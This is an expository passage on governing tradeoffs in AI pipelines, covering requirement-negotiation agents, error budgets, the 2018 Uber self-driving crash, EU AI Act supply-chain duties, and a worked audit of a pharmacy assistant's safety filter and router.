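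QUARE starts from a short project description, from which each agent writes its own list of requirements. The software looks for pairs with similar wording, and a language model sorts these into duplicates, competition for a limited resource, and contradictions. The agents then have up to three rounds to propose, criticize and revise. The procedure is meant to approximate a search for the requirement r with the highest weighted score:

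w₁Q₁(r) + w₂Q₂(r) + … + w₅Q₅(r)

Q₁ is how well the requirement serves the first quality, and w₁ is that quality's weight. If the agents don't agree within three rounds, a later step uses the weights to settle the conflict.

One test involved a self-driving car that combines data from several sensors. The safety agent allowed 500 milliseconds for this, to check the data thoroughly, while the efficiency agent required 30. After three rounds, they agreed on a fast process that finishes within 30 milliseconds at least 99% of the time, and a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds that runs separately when something looks abnormal. During that check, the car keeps planning with the fast result.

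This approach is cleverer than a compromise, but it does not remove the tradeoff. At 30 meters per second, a car could travel 15 meters in half a second on data that the thorough check is about to reject. Somebody responsible for the car has to decide whether to accept that risk. OpenAI's default for guardrails involves the same kind of risk, because it lets an agent start before the check has finished.

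Cheng and colleagues compared QUARE with two earlier multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, on five projects, including a cash machine and a library system. They rebuilt both earlier systems from published descriptions because the original code was unavailable.

| Result | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements written per project | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Share of relevant industry rules addressed | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
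| Share of detected conflicts that the agents resolved | 66.7% | 46.7% | 25.0% |

QUARE's large lead on industry rules may not be a result of negotiation. Cheng and colleagues credit a later step, missing from the other systems, that checks the requirements against the rules. But they also report that this step leaves the requirements unchanged, so it is hard to see how it could have raised the figure. Differences between the systems were also smaller when people rated the requirements than when a language model did. The model rated the feasibility of QUARE's requirements at 4.97 out of 5 and MARE's at 3.73, while two people who did not know which system had written them gave 4.30 and 4.27.

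QUARE's low resolution rate partly reflects its thoroughness, since it detected 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. For every 100 conflicts MARE found, MARE resolved about 67, while QUARE would have found 320 and resolved 80 through negotiation. The weights, which are all equal by default, would settle the other 240, so they affect the outcome more than the negotiation does.

### Recording why a requirement survived

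A weighted score gives a result without a reason. A follow-up paper, *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), replaces the weighted step with rules from a theory of argument that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Every proposal, criticism and revision counts as an argument, and one argument can attack another. The software accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if already accepted arguments attack all of its attackers.

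In a simplified version of the car example, the efficiency agent's objection attacks the 500-millisecond proposal. The safety agent's revision, with its fast and thorough processes, attacks both the objection and the original proposal. Nothing attacks the revision, so the software accepts it. An auditor can trace the attacks to see why the software rejected the 500-millisecond limit.

The rules can have the odd effect of accepting a proposal alongside the revision meant to replace it. In the full negotiation, the second of two revisions defeated the first, and the efficiency agent's final agreement defeated that agent's first objection. No surviving argument attacked the original proposal, so the software accepted its 500-millisecond limit again, together with the final revision, and left a later step to merge the two.

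A harder case arises when two requirements conflict with each other. In an extended version of the car project, the efficiency agent's fast process conflicted with the sustainability agent's limit on power. Under grounded semantics, the cautious version of ArgRE's rules, the software accepts neither requirement and refers the gap to a person. Under preferred semantics, the more permissive version, either requirement could stand, and the software chooses by priority. Cheng and colleagues ranked safety first, efficiency second and sustainability third, so the software kept the fast process and set aside the power limit. The project's numerical weights for efficiency and sustainability are both 0.175, so somebody had to decide separately which ranked higher.

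Three raters scored how well each system justified its decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. ArgRE averaged 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a version without the argument rules. Raters saw ArgRE's argument records but only a final list from the other version, which favored ArgRE. The comparison also covered just 21 requirements, and the raters agreed only weakly with one another. ArgRE could trace 40.9% of its accepted requirements back to an original proposal, so most lacked a complete history.

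Keeping the records may reduce coverage of industry rules. ArgRE's requirements addressed 84.7% of the relevant rules, compared with 98.2% without the argument layer, mainly because the software discards earlier proposals that later ones replace. With only five projects, the difference could be due to chance. ArgRE also took about 140 seconds per run instead of 55.

An expert can delete an attack and see the new result in under a second. For example, a pharmacist who thought an objection to a safety check was mistaken could remove the objection and see which requirements would return, without repeating the negotiation.

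### Choosing who does each task

A system can also settle tradeoffs task by task when it chooses who does the work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework in which a delegating agent would divide a job, invite bids from other agents or people, and weigh the bids on cost, speed, quality, privacy and uncertainty.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant needs someone to translate a patient's instructions and receives three bids. The figures are invented.

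| Bidder | Price | Expected accuracy | Likely range | Sees the patient's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 95% | 94–96% | Yes |
| B | $0.04 | 90% | 80–97% | No |
| C | $0.12 | 93% | 90–96% | Yes |

The delegating agent can rule out C, because A is cheaper, more accurate and more predictable, and no worse for privacy. The framework has the agent look for a Pareto optimal choice, meaning that no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. A and B both qualify. Choosing A over B means paying six cents more and revealing a name to gain five points of expected accuracy and a narrower range. Tomašev and colleagues leave this decision to the preferences of whoever delegates the task, so the pharmacy would have to tell its agent how much a patient's privacy is worth.

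The weighing would continue after the work starts. If a bidder falls behind or a better one appears, the delegating agent can move the task if the benefits of switching outweigh the drawbacks. It would stop a failing task or call a person if the action cannot be undone. Very small tasks would skip the process because negotiating could take more resources than the work itself. Somebody would also have to decide how small a task must be to skip it.

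Tomašev and colleagues worry that a task could be passed back and forth between two barely qualified agents, and suggest waiting periods and rising fees to prevent it. AURA's dwell time is one such waiting period, and it caused only 2% of the rejections in the AURA experiment. This is weak evidence against waiting periods in general, since the invariants may have blocked most of the changes that the dwell time would have caught.

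Under the framework, an agent should also hand over a task only if it can check the result precisely, and should otherwise divide the task into smaller pieces. This would catch many plain mistakes. But Shen and colleagues found that limits tended to disappear when agents divided a job, and those that are hard to check may be the most likely to disappear. Software can easily verify that a refill reminder is under 50 words and names the right medicine, but it is much harder to verify that the reminder does not press someone to buy a medicine they no longer need, and dividing the job further would not help.

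### A method for designers

Gravara and colleagues offer a method for system designers. The designer first chooses how to arrange the components, using eight common patterns, and then chooses the models and settings. The method describes each pattern's expected side effects, so the designer can see the tradeoffs before building anything.

For example, a company can save money with a router, which chooses a model before the question is answered, or with a cascade, which tries the cheap model first and moves to a stronger one only if the answer looks poor. A router is cheaper when it judges the question correctly, but if it misjudges, the answer may be wrong. A cascade doesn't have to guess, but the company pays for both models on hard questions. At the pharmacy's prices, a hard question would cost $0.03 with a router that sent it straight to the large model. In a cascade it would cost $0.032,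 and the customer would have to wait for both models to answer.

The method also lets designers use one pattern to offset another's weakness. For example, a system that sends more questions to a cheap model can recover some accuracy by giving that model better documents.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each of the pharmacy's five components had four settings, there would be 4⁵, or 1,024, configurations to compare. Gravara and colleagues configured their prototypes by hand and list automatic search as a challenge for future work. Such a search would look for configurations that meet a company's targets for accuracy, delay and cost, so the company would have to set those targets first.

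### Where the values come from

All four kinds of software make the balance steadier or easier to see, but people have to supply the values behind it. If Cheng and colleagues had ranked sustainability above efficiency, the same rules would have kept the power limit and put off the fast process. If the pharmacy told its delegating agent that privacy mattered more than accuracy, the agent would pick bidder B, again with no change to the software.

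This is still an improvement on five teams with five unrelated measures. A manager can read, question and change a global reward, a priority order or a set of weights in one place. The pharmacy's current balance is spread across a threshold, a budget, a passage count and several other settings, and nobody could work it out from any one of them.

But even a weight that is easy to find may not have been chosen by anyone. If the pharmacy used QUARE with its default weights, safety would count for 20% of the score because there are five agents. An engineer who added a sixth agent for ease of use would reduce that to about 17%, perhaps without realizing that the change affected safety.

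## Where authority over the balance can sit in an organisation

If adding a sixth agent lowers the weight on safety, somebody has to notice the change and be able to reverse it. The pharmacy could give that job to one of its component teams, a product owner for the whole assistant, or an executive. People outside the management chain may also hold part of the authority, whether they are the people who assemble bought-in parts, customers or a regulator.

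### Six possible owners

The table compares the candidates. Its last column lists tendencies, which depend mostly on what each candidate can see and what it is judged on.

| Possible owner | Can see | Can change | Tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component team | Its own component's scores and errors | Its own threshold, prompt or model | Customers whom other components affect |
| Product owner | Results for the whole product | Targets for every component, if the company allows it | People who don't use the product but could suffer from it |
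| Executive | Finances, legal risks and summary reports | Budgets, staffing, rules and launch dates | Small groups whose problems disappear in an average |
| Integrator of bought-in parts | How the parts behave together | Suppliers, the order of the parts and any settings that suppliers offer | People outside its contracts |
| User | Their own answers and waiting time | The settings on the screen | Anyone else whom an answer could hurt |
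| Regulator | Incidents and reports from many companies | Legal limits, required tests and penalties | People who would benefit from a product that it delays |

At the pharmacy, a product owner could weigh a stricter filter against a better answering model, which no component team can do. But if the finance department still sets the router's budget, the product owner can only ask finance to change it.

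An executive can change several things at once, as Zuckerberg did when he reset Meta's balance, but is unlikely to have read a sample of blocked questions. Integrators may see exactly what is going wrong but be unable to fix it, like the developers who could add a fallback to Fable 5 but could not narrow its safety margin.

User settings work best when the person choosing also bears the consequences. A customer who prefers a quick answer about opening hours risks only a wasted trip. Someone who switches off the filter to ask how to poison a relative puts another person at risk, so the pharmacy should not leave that setting to customers. Regulators can set limits to protect third parties, but they usually learn about problems late and cannot adjust a threshold every week.

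### A tradeoff agreed in advance

Google uses a method to settle the tradeoff between release speed and reliability before anyone argues about it. Its developers want to release features quickly, while its site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, want fewer changes because changes cause roughly 70% of outages. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that teams usually reach an informal balance, but can rarely prove that it reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skills.

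The alternative is an error budget, the amount of failure that a service may have in a given period:

error budget = 1 − reliability target

A target of 99.9% leaves a failure budget of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in thirty days. A Google speaker gives the same figure in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. When failures have used it up, releases stop until the service meets its target again.

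Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once. A service with three million requests in four weeks and a 99.9% target can fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

Several people share the authority. Product managers set the target, and monitoring software measures the result. Reliability engineers enforce the target, which works only if they have the power to stop a launch. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says the target needs an owner "empowered to make tradeoffs" between new features and reliability, normally the product manager, or the chief technology officer in a small company. Developers and reliability engineers also have to agree to the target and to a written policy for when it is missed.

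Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) gives such a policy for an imaginary online game. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts every change except urgent repairs and security fixes. If another team's service caused the failures, the game's developers can keep working on features as long as the other team has frozen its own releases. The chief technology officer settles disagreements.

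The budget gives developers a reason to be careful, since a bad release can delay their next one. It also discourages excessive caution, because Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team whose service greatly exceeds the target has probably given up useful features. In one of Google's examples, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would protect $900 of a service's $1 million in revenue, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

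Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a long freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

The pharmacy could set a similar budget for wrongly blocked questions. If the product owner allowed the filter to block 1% of the week's 99,000 harmless questions, the budget would be 990. The filter's team could then lower the threshold somewhat from 0.8, but not as far as 0.6, which blocks 2,500 harmless questions. The budget would give the team its own reason to stop lowering the threshold, which it did not have before.

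### Harms that do not fit a budget

Error budgets work well for failures that are frequent, similar and easy to count. Google acknowledges that harm and loss of trust are hard to measure, and says it concentrates on unplanned downtime to keep the problem manageable. It also describes two faults in a contacts app. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Google would consider shutting down the whole service while it repaired the second fault, however few requests the fault affected.

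Suppose the pharmacy allows 0.1% of its answers to be wrong. Over four weeks it gives about 400,000 answers, so the budget is about 400 errors. An answer that kills someone would use as much of that budget as a wrong closing time.

When a harm is rare, four weeks without a case also give the product owner very little evidence that a change was safe. If one answer in a million leads to a dangerous overdose, the pharmacy should expect 0.4 cases in four weeks, and about 67% of four-week periods would have none. If a change to the router doubled that rate, about 45% would still have none.

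Many harms are never counted. A failed request produces an error code, but a wrong dose looks like any other successful answer unless a pharmacist reads it or the customer complains. The pharmacy could handle severe harms separately, for example by suspending dosage answers after a single confirmed overdose and testing changes on difficult dosage questions before release. Google's *Introduction* similarly exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from its rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target.

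### Decisions that nobody can judge

Giving someone authority does not ensure that they can use it well. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that companies using AI agents to write software increasingly make decisions that nobody both controls and understands. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision D as follows, where E is any person or body:

vacuum(D) = D happened, and no E has both authority over D and capacity for D

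Authority here means the formal right to put the decision into effect, whether or not the holder understands the decision. Capacity means the ability to understand, in the time available, what went into the decision and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it.

Their claim about scale compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number a person can properly check in that time. Suppose the pharmacy's agents place 2,000 orders a week, each order takes three minutes to check, and one pharmacist works 40 hours. G is 2,000 and H is 800, so the pharmacist can approve every order only by spending 1.2 minutes on each.

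Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some factor τ, checking stops affecting the result and approval becomes a ritual. They assume that:

- agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them
- a person must formally approve each one
- nobody is responsible for decisions in batches
- the organization rewards speed over careful checking
- the organization assigns responsibility one decision at a time

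They add that more automated tests make matters worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the test results instead of the code.

The paper contains no data, and Romanchuk and Bondar maintain that it needs none because some G will always be too large for a given H. That is true arithmetically, but it does not show that checking collapses suddenly, as they claim, because the time per order falls gradually as orders increase. The pharmacist could also check 800 orders properly and leave 1,200 unchecked, which would be risky but would not make every approval meaningless.

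Two of the assumptions also rule out an obvious solution, making someone responsible for a whole batch. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves list this as one of three possible solutions, along with limiting the number of decisions and letting the software decide while the organization accepts liability. Their argument shows that individual sign-off cannot keep up with unlimited automation, but someone may still be able to take responsibility for the results.

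Whether their claim about automated tests holds depends on how a company uses the tests. If the tests only give the pharmacist more green ticks to look at, they may well reduce attention to the orders. If they reliably clear 1,400 routine refills, only 600 orders remain, and the pharmacist has time for all of them. The refills would then go through without a person checking each one, though someone could have checked the rule that exempts them.

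The manager who sent 2,000 orders to one pharmacist also made a decision. They had authority over the workload and could have worked out how little time each order would get, so the pharmacist's lack of time does little to excuse them.

The argument applies less directly to the balance. Setting a threshold is a single decision that affects 100,000 questions a week, and a product owner can spend days on it. The more likely obstacle is that five teams hold the necessary information.

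### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a tradeoff much like a safety filter's. A car will often brake for nothing if it brakes hard for every suspected obstacle, but it may brake too late if it waits to be sure.

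Uber was worried about false alarms, so when avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking, its software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the human operator during that second. If braking at up to 7 meters per second squared could still prevent the collision after that, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

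| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software recognized the emergency, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, the alert sounded and the car began a gradual slowdown |
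| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the woman. The delay only partly explains that speed. Braking at the permitted maximum for the last 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by about 19 miles per hour, but the software also limited how abruptly braking could build up, so the car would have slowed by only about eight. The four seconds before that mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognized her as a pedestrian and braked in time to avoid her.

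Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

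But the NTSB also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed, along with its failure to guard against operators' inattention. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation gets more reliable. Uber had cameras that could have shown whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

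Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during testing, because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Each of these choices had a sensible reason, but together they left one distracted person as the last safeguard. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to assess the combined risk.

Romanchuk and Bondar's explanation concerns reviewers who have too much to do, so it does not fit this case well. The operator had the authority to brake and, if attentive, enough time to judge the situation. The operator's capacity failed because there was too little to do. A company that makes a person the final check therefore has to consider boredom as well as workload.

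After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, so the old setting may have done little to prevent them. But Uber was now testing the cars at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45, and the result might not hold at higher speeds.

### One owner or several

The strongest reason to have one owner is that some improvements require changes in several places. The swap between the pharmacy's website and app filters required authority over both. A single owner also has to explain the result to customers and managers.

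Divided ownership can produce stalemate or evasion. Google describes how traditional operations teams tried to prevent outages by adding launch reviews, sometimes with a check for every past problem. Developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", which avoided the reviews. The operations teams had a formal veto, but some of the risk moved to changes they did not review.

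However, an owner whom the company rewards for growth has a reason to underestimate harm. Uber's head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager. The company later created a separate safety department, moved operational safety and training into it, and let any employee request a halt to testing. The NTSB considered these changes a beginning. The changes cannot show how well an independent department withstands commercial pressure, because Uber had by then resumed testing only on a one-mile loop.

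Accountants and banks use separation of duties for a similar reason, so that the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. Under the same rule at the pharmacy, the router's team could propose a cheaper model, but someone else would have to approve the loss of accuracy.

A second approver works much like a second filter. Suppose the product owner and a safety team each reject 10% of good changes and approve 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent and both must approve, the pharmacy will reject 19% of good changes but approve only 4% of bad ones. A safety team needs its own data as well as its own manager, because if it relies on the product owner's test results, the two will tend to miss the same problems and the veto will protect customers less.

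A team with a veto also needs some reason to say yes. A safety team that answers only for harm has the same incentive to be too strict as the pharmacy's filter team. An error budget reduces this problem by limiting the veto to cases that everyone agreed on beforehand. Senior managers can still bring commercial pressure back into the decision, since Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer, and Google admits that developers may not accept a freeze unless management insists.

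For the pharmacy, the best arrangement is probably for one person to set the exchange rate between missed harmful questions and wrong blocks, and for another to hold a narrow veto. The product owner could decide that one missed harmful question is as bad as nine wrong blocks and set every threshold accordingly. The chief pharmacist, who would report directly to the board, could halt any change that produced a dangerous dose in testing, but would have to give a written reason. Changes would take longer, and the two would sometimes disagree. The examples from Google and Uber make this arrangement plausible, but neither company compared it with the alternatives.

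### When the parts come from different companies

Inside one company, a chief executive can order two teams to cooperate. But many pipelines include parts from several companies, and no executive is in charge of all of those companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* credits Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) with an early account of how responsibility for developing, deploying and running AI systems falls on many organizations as the systems become more modular.

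The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a version of this problem in 1996, when she listed "many hands" among four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to those barriers and finds that machine learning adds new difficulties.

Supply chains make a tradeoff harder to see and to control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and may not realize they have created a risk.

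Suppose the supplier of the pharmacy's filter retrains it, and harmless questions about children's medicines now score 0.82 instead of 0.75. The pharmacy's threshold is still 0.8, so the filter starts blocking them. The supplier may see better results on its own tests, and the pharmacy will see the same setting as before. The balance between blocking harmful questions and answering harmless ones has changed, although neither company decided to change it.

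Holding the pharmacy responsible gives customers one place to complain and encourages the pharmacy to choose suppliers carefully. But the pharmacy cannot undo the retraining. It could insist on a contract that requires notice of changes, continued access to the old version for a period, and test results near its own threshold. A large pharmacy chain might get such terms, but a single shop would probably have to accept whatever balance suited the supplier's typical customer.

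### Shared duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with supply chains mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. It places most duties on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

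Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a company takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

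This makes one company responsible for each high-risk system as a whole and entitles it to some of the information it needs. A written agreement could cover the retrained filter. However, the article does not set how many wrong blocks the companies should accept for each harm prevented.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The 2024 wording of Article 25 may therefore be out of date. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. Until the rules apply, a company that wants these protections has to negotiate them itself.

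The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, service efficiency or better performance do not count. In a regulated medical product, a filter that blocks dangerous advice could therefore be a safety component, while a router meant only to save money probably would not be. Yet the router can make the product less safe by sending a difficult question about drug interactions to a weak model, so a definition based on each part's intended purpose can miss harm that comes from the parts' combined behavior.

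For one kind of harm, the amendments come closer to setting a limit on the whole system. They prohibit providers from offering AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent it. The EU names guardrails and content filters among these safeguards. Providers therefore have to guard against misuse by others, whereas deployers break the rule only if they use a system to make such material. Safeguards can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of harm, so providers and regulators still have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

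Which regulator supervises an AI system also depends on who built its parts. The EU's AI Office generally supervises a system when one corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If the pharmacy built its assistant on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant and the European Commission the model. An investigator looking into a dangerous answer might then need records from two companies and help from a second regulator.

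## How to audit the balance a pipeline strikes

Even with every company's records, an investigator would have to work out what balance the pharmacy's assistant strikes and who set it. An auditor can do this in five steps: list the settings that trade one quality for another, estimate the exchange rate each one implies, measure the whole assistant, change components to see how they affect one another, and read the history of each setting. In the example that follows, the filter's threshold is 0.6 and the audit results are invented.

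### Listing the tradeoff points

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, suits the first step. Kazman and colleagues demonstrated it on a system that reports furnace temperatures to 16 computers. With one server and 24 power-supply failures a year, the system would be down for about 279 hours. A second server would cut downtime to about 18 hours and the longest wait for a reading from 41 seconds to 21. But whenever one server failed, the other would have to serve all 16 computers at the old speed, which would happen on more than 22 days a year. The engineers noticed this only when they considered speed and reliability together.

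The evaluators find tradeoff points by first listing sensitivity points, where a design change noticeably affects some quality, and then looking for those that affect several qualities.

Barbacci's *SEI Architecture Analysis Techniques and When to Use Them* (2002) describes a later version with nine steps. An outside team runs two meetings of two or three days each, a few weeks apart. At the first, a small, mostly technical group hears about the business goals and the design, then draws a utility tree. The tree starts with broad qualities such as speed and security and branches into specific scenarios, which the group rates for importance and difficulty. At the second meeting, a larger group, which can include users, buyers and maintenance staff, proposes more scenarios and checks the first group's results.

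The pharmacy would invite its five teams, the finance department, pharmacists who work at the counter, and some customers. Part of their utility tree might look like this.

| Quality | Scenario | Type | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Someone asks in innocent-sounding words how to get a controlled painkiller, and the assistant declines | Ordinary use | High | High |
| Access | A parent asks for the largest safe dose of a toddler's fever medicine and gets an answer | Ordinary use | High | High |
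| Speed | Questions double in flu season, and replies still take under five seconds | Growth | Medium | Medium |
| Reliability | The large model is unavailable for a day, and the assistant still answers dosage questions correctly | Unexpected stress | High | High |

Lowering the filter's threshold helps with one of the first two scenarios and hurts the other, so the threshold is a tradeoff point. In the remaining scenarios, the group would also find tradeoff points in the router's budget, the number of passages, the number of retries, and what the assistant does when the filter fails to run, a setting that no team's target covers.

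Most of the evidence that ATAM works comes from its users' opinions. *The Impact of Conducting ATAM Evaluations on Army Programs* (Nord, Bergey and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 12 US Army programs that had used ATAM or a related workshop. All 12 reported a better understanding of their requirements, design decisions and risks, and eight reported a better architecture. Only a minority expected to save money or time overall. The institute that developed ATAM also ran the survey, and it did not compare these programs with similar ones that had not used the method.

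In an early evaluation of an Army battlefield system, the contractor had raised no scenarios about speed or reliability. The evaluators found that the commander's computer and its only backup exchanged far more data than any other pair, so an enemy could have identified and targeted both without breaking the encryption.

### Recovering the exchange rates

Because the filter's scores are not calibrated, pharmacists have to read questions that scored close to 0.6, without seeing the scores or what the filter did. Suppose they find that five of 200 are harmful. Near the threshold, the pharmacy is then turning away 39 harmless questions for each harmful one it stops. This is worse than the average of 20 to one for lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, because the newly blocked questions closest to 0.6 are the least likely to be harmful.

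Five harmful questions are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be from about 16 to 120. If the pharmacists read 2,000 questions and found 50 harmful ones, the range would narrow to about 30 to 53.

The auditor can also compare components that spend money for the same result. Suppose the router uses the large model whenever an additional correct answer costs less than $0.50. The output check sends doubtful answers back for retries, which cost $0.03 each. Of the last retries it allows, one in 50 turns a wrong answer into a right one, so each additional correct answer costs $1.50. If the pharmacy moved $150 a week from these retries to the router, it would lose about 100 correct answers and gain about 300, provided the router had enough questions near its cutoff.

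The difference could still be justified if the output check mostly corrects dangerous doses while the router mostly prevents mistakes about opening hours. To find out, pharmacists could grade the severity of both groups of errors without knowing which component would have fixed them. The two prices are consistent if the errors the output check corrects are about three times as serious as those the router prevents. If they are equally serious, the pharmacy is wasting money.

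### Measuring the whole assistant

Next, the auditor follows a sample of questions from when they arrive until the customer gets an answer, gives up or calls the counter.

| Measure | What the teams report | The whole assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions stopped | 90% by the filter | 92% |
| Harmless questions blocked | Nothing | 4.0% |
| Correct answers | 90% of the answers given | 86% of harmless questions asked |
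| Delay | 1 second for the document search | Usually 4 seconds, but over 12 for one customer in 20 |
| Cost | $0.01 per question for the models | $0.08 per correct answer |

The filter blocks 2,500 of the week's 99,000 harmless questions, and the output check withholds answers to another 1,500. The other 95,000 customers get an answer, and 90% of those answers, or 85,500, are correct. The models cost about $970. But half of the 4,000 customers who get no answer call the counter, and each call takes $3 of a pharmacist's time, which adds $6,000. The router's team would look very successful if it halved its model costs, but that would lower the pharmacy's cost per correct answer by only about half a cent.

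The auditor should also break these figures down by type of customer. Suppose parents ask 10,000 of the harmless questions and get no answer to 1,600. Their rate is 16%, compared with 2.7% for everyone else, and the overall rate of 4.0% hides the difference.

Missed harms are the hardest to count. About 80 harmful questions a week get an answer, so a random sample of 1,000 answered questions would contain about one of them. The auditor can read more of the questions that scored just below the threshold, and can write harmful test questions and send them through the assistant. The test questions show which kinds get through, but not how often customers ask them.

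### Changing one component, then two

To learn what each component contributes, the auditor replays recorded questions through a copy of the assistant with one component removed, much as Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time. Using a copy keeps unsafe answers from reaching customers. The auditor then removes components in pairs.

| Removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
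| Nothing | 90% |
| Document search | 84% |
| Output check | 87% |
| Both | 76% |

Removing the search costs six points and removing the output check costs three, so one might expect to lose nine points without both. The actual loss is 14. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = both removed − search removed − check removed + nothing removed

76 − 84 − 87 + 90 = −5 points

The interaction is negative because the output check catches many of the mistakes that the search would have prevented. A manager who cut both components because neither seemed to contribute much would see more mistakes than the separate removals suggested. A positive interaction would mean that the two components depend on each other, so removing one does less damage once the other is gone.

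The assistant cannot work without an answering model, so the auditor would swap in another version instead of removing it. The auditor can also vary settings this way, for example by testing each of three thresholds with five passages and with fifteen.

Five components form ten pairs, and an interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because the calculation combines four test runs instead of two, each of which adds random error. If every run uses a separate random sample, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many questions per run. Using the same questions in every run usually reduces the error. The auditor can also start with the pairs that seem likely to affect the same quality, based on the utility tree.

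### Reading the change record

The last step is to find out how each setting got its current value. At the pharmacy, the auditor might piece this together from software logs, messages and interviews.

| Setting | Who changed it | Reason | Evidence at the time | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold, from 0.8 to 0.6 | An engineer on the filter's team | A complaint about a missed question | 50 test questions, all harmful | Nobody outside the team |
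| Router's price for a correct answer, from $1.50 to $0.50 | A finance manager | Quarterly savings target | A cost forecast | The product owner, whom nobody asked |
| Number of passages, still five | Nobody | Supplier's default | None | Nobody had to approve it |
| Number of retries, from one to three | The chief pharmacist | A wrong dose | 200 graded answers | The product owner, who agreed |

According to the record, the router and the output check differ because finance lowered the router's limit to save money. Both had been set to spend up to $1.50 for a correct answer. Nobody had decided that errors at the router mattered less. The finance manager had authority over the budget but couldn't judge how the cut would affect the answers.

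The test of the filter's new threshold used only harmful questions, so it could measure only the benefit. The engineer who reported that the change had no drawbacks may have been sincere.

The auditor should give more weight to reasons people recorded at the time than to explanations they offer later. The record should also include suppliers' updates, such as a retrained filter.

### Tracing a single failure

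The change record covers settings that affect thousands of questions. When one answer hurts someone, people also want to know which component caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether software can identify that component. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of AI agents. Three experts labeled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

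An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds. An error at step t of run τ is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

When several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The experts spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels. At best, language models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

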